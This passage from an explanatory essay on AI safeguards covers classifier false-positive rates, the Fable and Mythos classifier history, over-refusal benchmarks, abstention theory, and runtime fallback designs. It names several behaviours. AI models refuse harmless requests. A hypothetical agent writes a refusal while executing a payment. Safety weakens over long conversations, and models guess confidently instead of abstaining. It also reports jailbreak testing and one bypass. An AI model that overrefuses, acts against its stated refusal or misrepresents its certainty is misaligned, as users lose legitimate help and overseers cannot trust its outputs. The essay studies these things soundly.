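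The other improvements are less clear. Refusals fell from 0.38% in the 2025 paper to 0.05%, but the researchers' own rebuilt version of the 2025 design refused only 0.073%, so most of the fall must have come from something other than the new structure. The final system refuses slightly more than the two versions before it. Attackers found one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, but they would have found only about 1.75 at the exchange classifier's rate, so the difference could easily be luck. The gap between the new systems and the 2025 design is stronger evidence of better resistance to attack.

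In about 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system, meaning a single technique that gets it to answer most of the forbidden questions in a field. This is encouraging, but the two-stage version without the probe also withstood its paid trial before expert testers outside the programme broke it with automated tools and considerable effort.

### A million requests, a hundred of them harmful

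Even an error rate that looks tiny can produce mostly false alarms, as in the earlier example of fraudulent invoices. The problem is worse for chatbots because harmful requests are probably rarer than fraudulent invoices and the traffic is much larger.

If 100 out of a million requests are harmful, a classifier that catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones will raise 95 correct alarms. It will also raise 9,999 false alarms, 1% of the other 999,900 requests. Fewer than one in 100 of its alarms will be correct.

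| Harmless requests wrongly flagged | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 95 | about 1,000 | about 9% |
| 0.05% | 95 | about 500 | about 16% |

Raising the catch rate barely changes the share of alarms that are false. Catching all 100 harmful requests would add five correct alarms, while cutting the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.1% would remove about 9,000 false ones. Missing those five requests may still matter more than annoying 9,000 users if one of the five would lead to an epidemic, so a developer can't choose the threshold by counting mistakes alone.

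A single alarm is therefore poor evidence about the person who set it off. At the rates in the first row of the table, a company that closed an account after one alarm would be wrong more than 99 times in 100. Declining one request is much milder, so a developer can justify it on much weaker evidence. Repeated alarms from the same account are stronger evidence, though a toxicologist will also set off many.

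The calculation also gives a rough check on real systems. Anthropic's 2026 classifier flagged 0.05% of traffic, or 500 requests in a million. If 100 of the million were harmful and the classifier caught every one, 400 of its 500 flags would still be wrong. Nobody knows how many requests are harmful, and the number surely differs between a homework app and a chatbot popular on hacking forums.

### How the margin moved for Claude Fable 5

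Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with unusually cautious classifiers. It also offered a small group of security partners the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, under the name Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic considered the model good enough at hacking and biological research to give criminals real help, and chose to release it early with broad blocks instead of waiting for precise ones. The classifiers covered computer security, biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competitor. They blocked most biology and chemistry requests of any kind.

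The classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. This figure is not comparable with the 0.05% above, because a session can contain hundreds of requests and is counted if even one is blocked. It is also an average over all users, so someone drafting emails may never have seen a block, while a biologist may have been blocked nearly every morning.

Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups. It blocks prohibited requests, such as writing ransomware, and high-risk dual-use requests, such as breaking into systems to test them. It often allows low-risk dual-use requests, such as scanning publicly accessible systems, but the safety margin blocks a large fraction of them. It intends to allow benign requests, such as debugging, although the margin blocks some of these too.

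In early tests of Fable 5's safeguards, an outside firm sent the model harmful security requests, with and without 30 publicly known bypass techniques, and it complied with none of them. These were single requests, which are easier to block than an attacker who keeps trying. Paid testers found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short initial test.

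Researchers at Amazon found a way to make Anthropic's Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that showed how to exploit one. The US government responded with an order that led Anthropic to withdraw the model for more than two weeks. When Fable 5 returned on 1 July, it had a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

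This probably did not improve security much. Anthropic found that several weaker models, including competitors' models, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. The company had an obvious interest in playing the report down. But if its tests are right, the bypass had reached only the safety margin, and programmers put up with more false alarms so that Fable 5 would withhold something attackers could get from other models.

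Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (7 August 2026) reports that a revision to the biology classifier cut the number of biology requests diverted to a less capable model by about 85%. Staff rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts inside and outside the company to comment, generated training data from the new rules and retrained the classifier. They then checked that it still generally triggered on dangerous and dual-use research. Most questions about lab results, symptoms and biology coursework now get through. Requests involving virology, toxicology and molecular design are still blocked, so the model remains of little use for professional drug research.

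The improvement came from better rules as well as a smaller margin. At launch, the classifier could not distinguish a patient's question about a blood test from an attacker's question about a pathogen, so the only safe setting blocked both. A classifier that can tell them apart lets the developer allow the patient's question while still blocking the attacker's.

Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September with stronger security abilities, so Anthropic widened the margin again. Even so, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. This may be partly because the rules now let any user look for vulnerabilities in source code. Logan Kelly, writing for the software vendor Waxell, quotes Anthropic's estimate that the security safeguards would intervene about 60% less often per Claude Code session than with Fable 5.

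With Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, blocks fell by about another 55% in early testing. They fell by about 60% in security and 40% in biology (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). Combined with the earlier reductions, these figures would put biology blocks at about 9% of their level at launch and security blocks at about 16% of their level under Fable 5. Both are rough estimates because the tests covered different products and periods.

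A drop in blocked requests does not by itself show that a classifier has improved, since switching the classifier off would eliminate them entirely. Anthropic says the safeguards in Fable 5.2 are as robust as those in Fable 5.1, but this is much harder for outsiders to check than the drop in blocked requests, which users can notice themselves.

The current restrictions are still broad. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, a help page, tells users to expect frequent blocks on security work and advises against using any Fable model for professional biology research or drug development. The company also blocks some requests about building advanced AI models. If a user tries to extract the model's private reasoning, it refuses the request and provides no substitute answer.

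Anthropic at first hid the blocks on AI development from users. In a statement that the programmer Simon Willison reproduces on his blog, the company explained that a visible safeguard has to be robust because people can probe it, while a hidden one can be narrower and cause fewer false positives. The company then called this "the wrong tradeoff" and made the blocks visible. The engineering argument is sound but incomplete, because users who don't know about a block can't report a mistaken one, and Saltzer and Schroeder's case for refusing by default depended on people complaining about mistaken refusals.

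### Refusing the harmless

Over-refusal is easiest to see when a harmless question contains an alarming word. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2024) collects 250 such questions, like how to "kill" a computer process, along with 200 unsafe ones. Meta's 2023 model Llama 2 refused 38% of the harmless questions outright. *OR-Bench* (Cui and colleagues, 2024) used about 80,000 generated prompts and found that models that refused more of the toxic requests generally refused more of the harmless ones too. Both kinds of test also need unsafe prompts, because a model that answers everything would score perfectly on the harmless ones.

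The Fable and Mythos models allow a cleaner measurement. They are the same network with different safeguards, so any difference in their scores comes from the safeguards. The blogger paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, points out that Anthropic's results for version 5.1 show such a gap on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. The security safeguards lowered Fable 5.1's score by about 5.1 points on tasks unrelated to security.

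The five-point loss comes from a few tasks that the safeguards cause to fail, while most tasks are unaffected. A safeguard can block an agent after an hour of work because one command resembles an attack, whereas a person who got a refusal in a chat would simply rephrase the question.

Users may also find it hard to tell what caused a block. Anthropic notes that its checks cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memories, so a paragraph in an attached document can cause a harmless request to be blocked. Because the checks also cover earlier messages, a user who switches back to Fable after a block may be blocked again until they edit the message that caused it.

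Anthropic's billing gives an indirect clue about where it blocks requests by mistake. The company charges for some requests that it blocks before answering, but only in the categories where it says false positives are rarest. As of September 2026, those included biology but not security, so the company presumably expects quite a few mistaken blocks in security.

Outside measurements of safety classifiers go out of date quickly. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an independent probe, tested Fable 5 on multiple-choice exam questions, with Claude Opus 4.8 for comparison. It warns that Anthropic can retune the classifier on its servers at any time without changing the model. A benchmark result may therefore describe only the classifier as it was when tested, and anyone relying on the result needs to know the test date.

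### Long conversations and agents

Refusal can weaken as a conversation grows longer. In an August 2025 post titled *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards worked more reliably in short, common exchanges and that parts of the safety training could degrade over long ones. For instance, ChatGPT might correctly direct someone to a suicide hotline when they first mentioned wanting to die, but after many messages it might give an answer that went against its training.

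Refusal safeguards can weaken in long conversations, which is a particular concern because the people who talk to a chatbot for hours include those in the most distress. The likely cause is that a model's reply depends on everything earlier in the conversation. After a hundred messages of sympathy and agreement, the model is more likely to sympathize and agree again, and most training examples are much shorter than such conversations.

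A separate classifier should help because it has no relationship with the user to preserve, but it also has to handle long conversations. Cunningham and colleagues cut conversations to 20,000 tokens when they compared their probe with other classifiers, so the comparison is little evidence of how well these classifiers work in a conversation that has run for weeks. Harm can also build up gradually without any single message crossing a threshold. Anthropic keeps data from its most capable models for 30 days partly to detect attacks that spread across many requests, but by the time a review finds such an attack, it is too late to refuse those requests.

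Refusal can fail in a different way in agents, because a refusal is text and an agent acts through tools. The assistant in the invoice example could write that it cannot send a payment to an unknown account and, in the same output, issue the instruction that sends it. The controlling program would carry out the instruction regardless of the written refusal. A test that checks only the written reply would record a successful refusal even though the payment was sent.

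Testers therefore need to check what happened to the account, the file or the server. The safeguard also has to cover tool calls, as the guardrails described earlier do. A request that looks harmful as a question can look routine when broken into steps. Anthropic designed Fable 5's security classifiers to cover both exploit writing and the stages of an attack, such as scouting a network and moving from one machine to the next. In Anthropic's tests, Fable 5 made no progress on such tasks with the classifiers on, though nobody was trying to evade them.

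### Do refusals hurt defenders more than attackers?

People who protect computer systems often have to attack them as part of the job. A penetration tester, for example, breaks into a client's network to find the holes before a criminal does. These defenders complain that models refuse them when they describe the job honestly, while criminals get around refusals by lying, splitting the request into innocent-looking pieces or using another model. A safeguard that worked like this would do more harm than good, since it would slow down only the people it was meant to protect.

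Anthropic describes penetration testing and exploit development as everyday work for security professionals, but blocks them in Fable 5. Defenders also regularly use some of the techniques it prohibits completely. A classifier can't reliably separate legitimate requests from criminal ones by their text, because the two can be identical. The difference is who is asking and whether the system's owner has given permission.

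The complaint is strongest where the blocked help is available elsewhere. This was true of the vulnerabilities in the Amazon report, so blocking help with them inconvenienced defenders and added only one step for attackers. The complaint is weaker for abilities that no other model has. An attacker who is refused can't turn to another model, and would have to deceive a classifier designed to handle lies. Defenders also lose something valuable, but a company can give it back to them by other means.

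It also follows that a block should expire once it no longer protects anyone. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A model that could have found the flaw before then would have given an attacker a large advantage. Every scanner now detects it, so refusing to find it protects nobody. Letting Fable 5.1 search source code for vulnerabilities was a step toward lifting such blocks.

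Developers mainly handle the abilities that remain dangerous by limiting them to verified users. The company checks who applicants are and what they do, then gives those it approves a version with looser safeguards. Anthropic began in April 2026, when it released an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, to a limited group of security defenders and infrastructure providers. It now takes applications through a Cyber Verification Program and a Life Sciences Verification Program. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Anthropic had recently expanded both programs. Successful applicants can use Mythos 5.2, which is the same model as Fable 5.2 with fewer restrictions.

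This gives the classifier the missing information about who is asking, and it comes from outside the conversation, where it is harder to fake. Defenders can benefit considerably. Pogorelec reports that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, told Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled its vulnerability discovery metrics compared with the previous version.

Anthropic also gives business customers outside the verification programme limited access to Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a product that scans their code for vulnerabilities and tracks the repairs. They can use the model for this defensive work but cannot freely ask it for anything else. This suits a company checking its own software, but not a tester who has to prove that a break-in would work.

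Verification has its own false positives and false negatives. A large firm can easily prove what it does, but a volunteer who maintains widely used free software may have little to show beyond the software itself. An applicant dealing with an attack cannot wait a week for a decision. A criminal who steals a verified account also gets its looser safeguards, so the company has to keep monitoring approved accounts.

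## Abstaining when the system may be wrong

Checking a user's identity doesn't help when the system doesn't know the answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dog owner who asks how much prednisone, a steroid, to give when the prescription is 5 mg per kilogram of body weight. The request is harmless, but the owner hasn't said how much the dog weighs. The dose would be 50 mg for a 10 kg dog and 150 mg for a 30 kg one. A system that names a number is guessing, and a wrong guess could hurt the dog.

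Abstention, unlike refusal, should end if the system becomes certain of the answer. The system should then tell the owner the dose, because its ignorance was the only reason not to. It should still refuse to help someone who wants to poison a neighbour's dog, because certainty would only make its answer more dangerous.

Some questions require a system to check both whether it knows enough to answer and whether the answer could be used for harm. If someone asks how many painkillers they can safely take at once, the answer may depend on their weight, their liver and what they have already taken that day. They may also be thinking of harming themselves. A system with one setting for "risky questions" has to treat both risks the same way. With separate checks, it can ask about other medicines in the ordinary case, but withhold the number and direct the person to help if the conversation suggests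 self-harm.

### How sure is sure enough

C. K. Chow published the standard rule in 1970. Let p be the probability that the system's answer is right, E the cost of an error and A the cost of abstaining, and let a right answer cost nothing. Answering is wrong with probability 1 − p, so on average it costs (1 − p) × E. It is worth answering when that is less than the cost of abstaining:

(1 − p) × E < A, which rearranges to p > 1 − A/E

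If the penalty is 10 for an error and 1 for abstaining, the system should answer only when it is more than 90% likely to be right. The average penalty for answering is 0.5 when the system is 95% likely to be right and 2 when it is 80% likely, compared with 1 for abstaining.

The confidence threshold for answering depends only on how bad an error is relative to an abstention. If an error is 100 times as bad, the threshold is 99%. The rule is useful only if an abstention is sufficiently less bad than an error. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) notes that when there are only two possible answers, an abstention has to be less than half as bad as an error, since a coin toss would be right half the time.

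The system only needs to determine whether p is above the threshold, not its exact value. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with a threshold of 80%, where probabilities of 88% and 96% lead to the same decision. Someone has to choose the penalties for errors and abstentions, which vary with the situation. Asking the dog owner for a weight takes a few seconds, so the penalty for abstaining can be small. If it is only 0.1, against 10 for an error, the threshold rises to 99%, so a system that can ask a quick question should do so even when p is fairly high.

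### Fewer answers, fewer mistakes

Coverage is the share of cases a system answers. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and usually lowers the error rate among the remaining answers, which researchers call selective risk. Suppose a pharmacy's assistant receives 1,000 questions a day. It is 98% likely to be right on 600 of them, 92% on another 200 and 60% on the last 200. With the same costs of 10 and 1, the results would be:

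| Rule | Coverage | Wrong answers | Error rate among answers | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer everything | 100% | 108 | 10.8% | 1,080 |
| Answer above 90% | 80% | 28 | 3.5% | 480 |
| Answer above 95% | 60% | 12 | 2.0% | 520 |
| Answer nothing | 0% | 0 | – | 1,000 |

The 95% rule has the lowest error rate of the three that allow any answers, but it does worse overall than the 90% rule because it gives up 200 answers to avoid only 16 errors. Answering everything is worse than answering nothing, even though the assistant is right 89% of the time.

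Chow also found that the slope of the curve plotting errors against abstentions equals the rejection threshold, as *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) recounts. The threshold here is the highest chance of error the system accepts. At a cost ratio of ten to one, it is 10%, so the system should abstain more as long as every ten extra abstentions remove more than one error. Moving from the first row of the table to the second removes four errors for every ten extra abstentions, while moving from the second to the third removes fewer than one.

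### When the confidence is wrong

All of this assumes that the system is calibrated, so that, for example, the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. Many systems are overconfident. If the pharmacy's assistant reports 95% confidence on 200 questions but is right on only 80% of them, it will answer them all under Chow's rule. The 40 errors will cost 400, twice as much as abstaining on all 200 questions.

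An underconfident assistant withholds good answers. If the assistant reports 85% confidence but is right 97% of the time, it abstains on 200 questions for a total penalty of 200, when answering them would have led to a penalty of 60.

*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that the rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. Developers can estimate them by asking the model for a percentage, generating two answers and checking whether they agree, or showing the model its own answer and asking whether it is true. They can then correct the estimates using questions with known answers. If answers the model rated 95% likely to be correct were right only 80% of the time, the controlling program can treat a 95% rating as 80%.

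A correction to a system's confidence scores may not carry over to different questions. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested small open models on two sets of trivia questions and had a separate, ordinary program use a confidence score to decide which answers to let through. The program did better than the models' own decisions at a threshold of 50% when the score had been corrected on questions like those in the test, but worse at 75% when the score had been corrected on one set and applied to the other. A hospital that calibrates its system on adult patients should therefore be wary of the system's confidence about children.

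### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a set of possible answers and guarantees how often the set will contain the right one, without assuming the model's confidence is accurate.

Suppose a hospital wants the right diagnosis to be in the set at least 90% of the time. It takes 99 past cases with known diagnoses and gives each a "surprise" score, which is high if the model considered the true diagnosis unlikely. The cut-off is the 90th lowest score. For a new patient, the set contains every diagnosis whose score is no higher than the cut-off. If the new patient is the same kind of case as the other 99, the score of their true diagnosis is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of all 100, so there is at least a 90% chance that it is among the lowest 90 and the diagnosis is in the set.

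The reasoning holds even if the model is badly overconfident, because the cut-off is based on the model's performance on real cases. A poor model produces larger sets. The system can answer when the set contains one diagnosis and abstain when it contains several.

The guarantee depends on an assumption called exchangeability, meaning roughly that the old and new cases come from the same source in no special order. A new disease, a different hospital or a change in who comes to the clinic can violate this assumption. The guarantee is also an average over all patients, so accuracy can be below 90% for the cases the system answers. Among 1,000 patients, the right diagnosis could be missing from 100 sets. If 500 patients get a single diagnosis and all 100 misses are among them, the system is wrong on 20% of the cases it answers.

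*Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) tested conformal prediction on language models answering medical questions. For one small Llama model, the prediction sets contained 3.7 answers on average under one test condition, so a doctor would still have much of the work of choosing between them. The model could also abstain, but it did so on fewer than 1% of questions and got only 54% right. After the researchers perturbed the questions, its accuracy fell to 42% and it abstained on about 9%.

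At the first of those rates, a clinic that relied on the model to pass difficult questions to a doctor would see about nine referrals and roughly 450 unflagged wrong answers per 1,000 questions. These figures illustrate how little protection a referral option gives if the model seldom uses it. They don't describe medical AI in general, because the model is small and a test is easier to control than a clinic.

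### Handing the case to a person

When a system abstains, someone else often has to answer the question. At 80% coverage, the pharmacy's assistant would refer 200 questions a day. If each takes a pharmacist five minutes, that is almost 17 hours of work a day, or more than two full-time jobs.

The cost of abstaining therefore depends on how busy the people are and how often they are wrong. If pharmacists get 5% of the referred questions wrong, their errors cost 0.5 per referral, half of the abstention cost assumed above. If the queue grows and their error rate rises to 15%, which is plausible given how poorly people review long queues, their errors cost 1.5 per referral. With another 0.5 for their time, abstaining costs 2, so the threshold falls to 80%. The referred questions are also harder than average, so a developer who uses the pharmacists' overall error rate will underestimate the cost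 of abstaining.

One solution is to cap the number of referrals. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* describes a method that minimises the cost of errors while keeping the share of rejected cases below a fixed limit. This limits the staff's workload but exposes more people to wrong answers. If the pharmacy allowed only 100 referrals a day, the assistant would have to guess on another 100 questions it is 60% sure of, and would give 40 more wrong answers. A cap also works badly when an unusual batch of questions arrives, because that is when referrals are most needed. It may be better to tell some people they will have to wait.

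### Tests that reward guessing

Language models often guess when they should abstain. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked an open model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" traces some false answers to the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. The model can't work out a stranger's birthday from a pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the theory predicts that the model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage, even if the text contains no mistakes.

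Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but most tests discourage it. A typical benchmark gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 points more on average than abstaining. Of ten influential benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, though possibly less than it gave for a fair answer containing invented facts. Developers choose between models, data and training methods partly by these scores, so the incentive to guess affects the models they build.

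They propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in each question. If a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses 9, answering has a positive expected score only above 90% confidence. This is Chow's rule again, because an abstention scores 1 point less than a right answer and an error scores 10 points less.

A follow-up paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, compares two OpenAI models on 4,326 short factual questions:

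| Model | Right | Wrong | Not answered | Cost per 100 questions (error 10, abstention 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 771 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 271 |

A leaderboard that counts only right answers would rank o4-mini above GPT-5-mini, although o4-mini gave almost four times as many wrong answers. GPT-5-mini also seems to have chosen well when to abstain. When the researchers told it never to abstain, its right answers rose by about 6 percentage points and its wrong answers by about 56. But if the penalty for an error is ten times the penalty for an abstention, a system that declined every question would beat both models, with a penalty of 100.

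### Do current models admit ignorance?

In 2025, Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions without a definite answer, including questions that lacked key details or rested on false assumptions. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. Two models trained to reason step by step abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from. They often expressed doubt in their reasoning but still gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models recognised internally that a problem was unsolvable but didn't say so. Kirichenko and colleagues found that instructions on when to abstain helped, but doubted that these would fix the underlying weakness.

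The best models now answer far more factual questions correctly and far fewer incorrectly. When the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2025) launched its AA-Omniscience test of factual knowledge in November 2025, even the best models scored only slightly above zero, meaning they gave barely more right answers than wrong ones. In Artificial Analysis' current *AA-Omniscience v1.1* results, which exclude questions that had become too easy, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with a score of 67. It answers 79% of the questions correctly, so it must get about 12% wrong and leave about 9% unanswered or partly answered.

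Most of that improvement could come from the model knowing more, because when Fable 5.2 does not give the right answer, it still gives a wrong one more than half the time. By Chow's reasoning, using it on these questions is better than always abstaining only if an error is less than about seven or eight times as bad as an abstention. The test is deliberately hard, so the model would do better on everyday questions, and it might also abstain more if told that errors were much worse than abstentions.

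Two versions of Google's Gemini 4 do much better by this measure. When they fail to give the right answer, they give a wrong one only 4% of the time. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, ranks third at 8%, presumably because it declines almost every question. Since a model can get a low rate this way, the rate means little without the share of questions the model answers correctly.

Models also respond to the wrong cues. In Moon's experiments, telling models to reply with either an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that instruction, raising the required confidence from 50% to 90% made almost no difference. Without it, some models declined questions at a low threshold but answered the same ones at a higher threshold, which is inconsistent with any fixed level of confidence in the answer. These models were small, whereas the four leading models in the follow-up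 paper did abstain more as the penalty for wrong answers rose. Even so, at the two highest penalties, all four scored worse than if they had never answered.

Models have particular trouble abstaining when a question lacks key information. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, gave five open models 142 factual questions in two versions. One version might ask for the tribe of the Native American leader Geronimo, and the other for the tribe of "this chief". Removing the key detail lowered the share of questions answered from 98.3% to 66.3%, mostly because the models asked for clarification. But the error rate among the remaining answers rose from 39.1% to 52.0%, so the models were still guessing on many questions when they should have asked for clarification.

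Users could not have spotted the guesses from the wording. About three-quarters of wrong answers contained no hedge such as "I think" or "might", and wrong answers were hedged about equally often whether the question was complete or incomplete. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and unhedged ones 40%, so the absence of a hedge was only weak evidence that an answer was right. Sadi and colleagues ran the reasoning models at their lowest setting, and more reasoning might have changed the error rates.

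Agents have to decide whether to act as well as what to say. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tested 17 leading models on 263 pairs of tasks that measured both acting and abstaining. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both correctly in 59.5% of pairs. On average, the models were 21 percentage points better at acting than at abstaining. They were no more careful with tasks that would change something than with tasks that only involved looking up information, although a mistaken payment is much harder to undo than a mistaken search. Newer models may do better, but a company would be unwise to rely on an agent's own hesitation to prevent mistaken payments.

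### Would people just switch to a system that guesses?

A developer might accept these arguments and still worry about losing customers. If one chatbot often says it does not know and its rival always has an answer, people may choose the rival and end up less safe. Training could also favor confident answers. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and that models trained on their ratings learn to sound confident.

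In one experiment in the follow-up to Kalai and colleagues' paper, GPT-5 answered each question twice and abstained if the answers disagreed. Its right answers fell from 49% to 42%, and its wrong answers fell from about 44% to 14%. That is a good trade for anyone harmed by errors, but a customer who compares only accuracy would see a worse product.

Whether people would leave probably depends on whether they find out about the errors. Participants in Jones and colleagues' experiments could tell a good advisor from a bad one only when they learned the correct answers. Someone asking trivia questions may never discover that an answer was false, but a hospital that audits its prescriptions will discover the errors, and it also bears the consequences. The objection is therefore strong for casual consumer use and weaker for professional buyers who keep records.

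Developers can also make abstentions less annoying. Instead of saying "I can't help with that", a system can abstain more usefully by asking how much the dog weighs, or by explaining how to calculate the dose and leaving the final figure to the vet. Models also need to abstain less as they learn more, which may be why Fable 5.2 can lead AA-Omniscience on both accuracy and net score. Where a wrong answer could injure someone and the user can't check it, developers may have to accept losing some customers to a rival product that abstains less.

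## Graceful degradation to a weaker model or fewer powers

Graceful degradation keeps a system working, but with a less capable model or fewer permissions, whereas a system that abstains leaves the work to someone else. For example, a chatbot can pass a question about computer security to an older model, and an agent that starts behaving oddly can lose its access to the bank but keep sorting invoices.

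Degradation makes a system safer only if the system detects the trouble in time, the switch to the reduced mode works, that mode is less dangerous than the normal one, and the people who rely on the system know that it has switched. Losing abilities can make a system more dangerous, as when a car's brakes fail. Aircraft engineers have worked out detection and switching in great detail. With chatbots, most of the argument has been about whether users know about the switch.

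### A simple controller behind a clever one

The standard design is the Simplex architecture. An advanced controller, which may be a neural network that nobody can fully verify, normally runs the machine, with a much simpler, verifiable controller as backup. A monitor tracks the machine and the advanced controller's commands, and switches control between the two controllers. According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), the purpose is to limit the advanced controller's authority, not to prove that it always behaves well.

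The difficulty is deciding when to switch, because the monitor has to do it while the backup can still succeed. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes states in which the system has not yet broken a rule from states in which it can still stay safe. A car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles an hour has not hit anything, but no controller can prevent the crash.

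For a car heading towards a wall, the limit is simple physics. A car at speed v that can slow down at rate a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. It also covers v × t during the time t that the monitor and brakes take to react. The backup can still succeed as long as the distance to the wall, d, satisfies:

d ≥ v × t + v²/(2a)

At 30 metres per second (108 km/h), with braking of 8 m/s² and a delay of half a second, the car travels 15 metres before it starts braking and about 56 more before it stops, or 71 in all. If it is 100 metres from the wall, the monitor can leave the advanced controller in charge for almost another second.

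The monitor repeats a calculation like this many times a second. It takes the advanced controller's latest proposed command, works out where the machine would be a moment later, and simulates the backup from there. If the backup would reach a condition it can safely stay in, the monitor lets the command through unchanged. Otherwise the backup takes over. For a car, the safe condition can be a standstill, but a fixed-wing aircraft has to keep flying, so it might fly in a holding circle. Engineers can also compute the whole safe region in advance, which reduces computation during operation but becomes impractical for complicated machines.

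The main advantage is that engineers can replace the advanced controller with a new neural network without repeating the safety proof, which covers only the monitor and the backup. But the proof depends on an accurate model of the machine and its surroundings. On a wet road where the car can slow at only 4 m/s², it would need about 128 metres to stop. At 100 metres, it would already be too late to brake, although the monitor had calculated that there was nearly a second to spare. Hobbs and colleagues also warn that having a backup does not remove the need for some confidence in the main controller.

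Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) showed in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that checks during use can replace the required advance proof that the backup is safe, so the backup can be a neural network too. In one case study, F-16 aircraft controlled by neural networks provably avoided colliding with each other even though the networks occasionally issued unsafe commands.

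The monitor also needs a rule for returning control. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes a version in which the advanced controller resumes once the system is safe and stable. If the monitor returns control as soon as the danger passes, it may have to switch to the backup again a moment later. Some systems are therefore "latched", meaning the backup stays in control until a specified release condition is met.

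### Pilots who were about to hit the ground

In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out while turning an F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft went into a dive and fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An alarm sounded in the cockpit, and the student's instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed him three times to recover. As Hobbs and colleagues recount, the third call came just as the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) took over. It rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

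The main controller in this case was a person, and the backup could only pull the aircraft up. Unlike the alarm and the radio calls, the pull-up did not need a conscious pilot.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots in *Auto GCAS*. EurAsian Times' *F-22 'Disaster Averted'* adds three F-22s, including one whose pilot became disoriented over Alaska in June 2020.

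This is unusually good evidence for a runtime safeguard, because an aircraft diving at the ground with an unconscious pilot would almost certainly have crashed. But the counts leave out any crashes the system failed to prevent and any unnecessary pull-ups. The laboratory also estimates that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of the crashes in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. Those crashes cause 75% of F-16 deaths, so if the estimate is right, the system could prevent nearly three-quarters of all F-16 deaths.

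Unneeded pull-ups matter because fighter pilots often fly low on purpose. Air Combat Command, the Air Force branch that operates the fighters, lists as a design requirement that the system activate only when necessary. Activating earlier would leave more room for error, but pilots might well switch the system off if it kept taking control from them during ordinary low flying.

Auto GCAS also solves an easier problem than a chatbot safeguard does. It can calculate the last moment at which pulling up will work, because the terrain is fixed and mapped and the aircraft's motion follows known physics, whereas a chatbot safeguard has no equation for the last moment at which a conversation about chemistry is still safe.

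### Passing the request to a weaker model

When a request to a Claude Fable model is blocked, a less capable fallback model can answer it instead. For example, if a user asks Fable 5.2 to write code that exploits a software flaw and a classifier flags the request, Anthropic's apps re-run it on an Opus model in the same conversation. The user sees a notice, and a label on the answer names the model that wrote it. This switch is also latched, so the conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back.

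The fallback depends on the topic. Some Opus models have their own fallbacks, which Anthropic describes in a second help page, *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*.

| Model the user chose | Offensive security | High-risk biology | Building advanced AI models | Extracting private reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | Blocked |
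| Opus 5.5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | Blocked |
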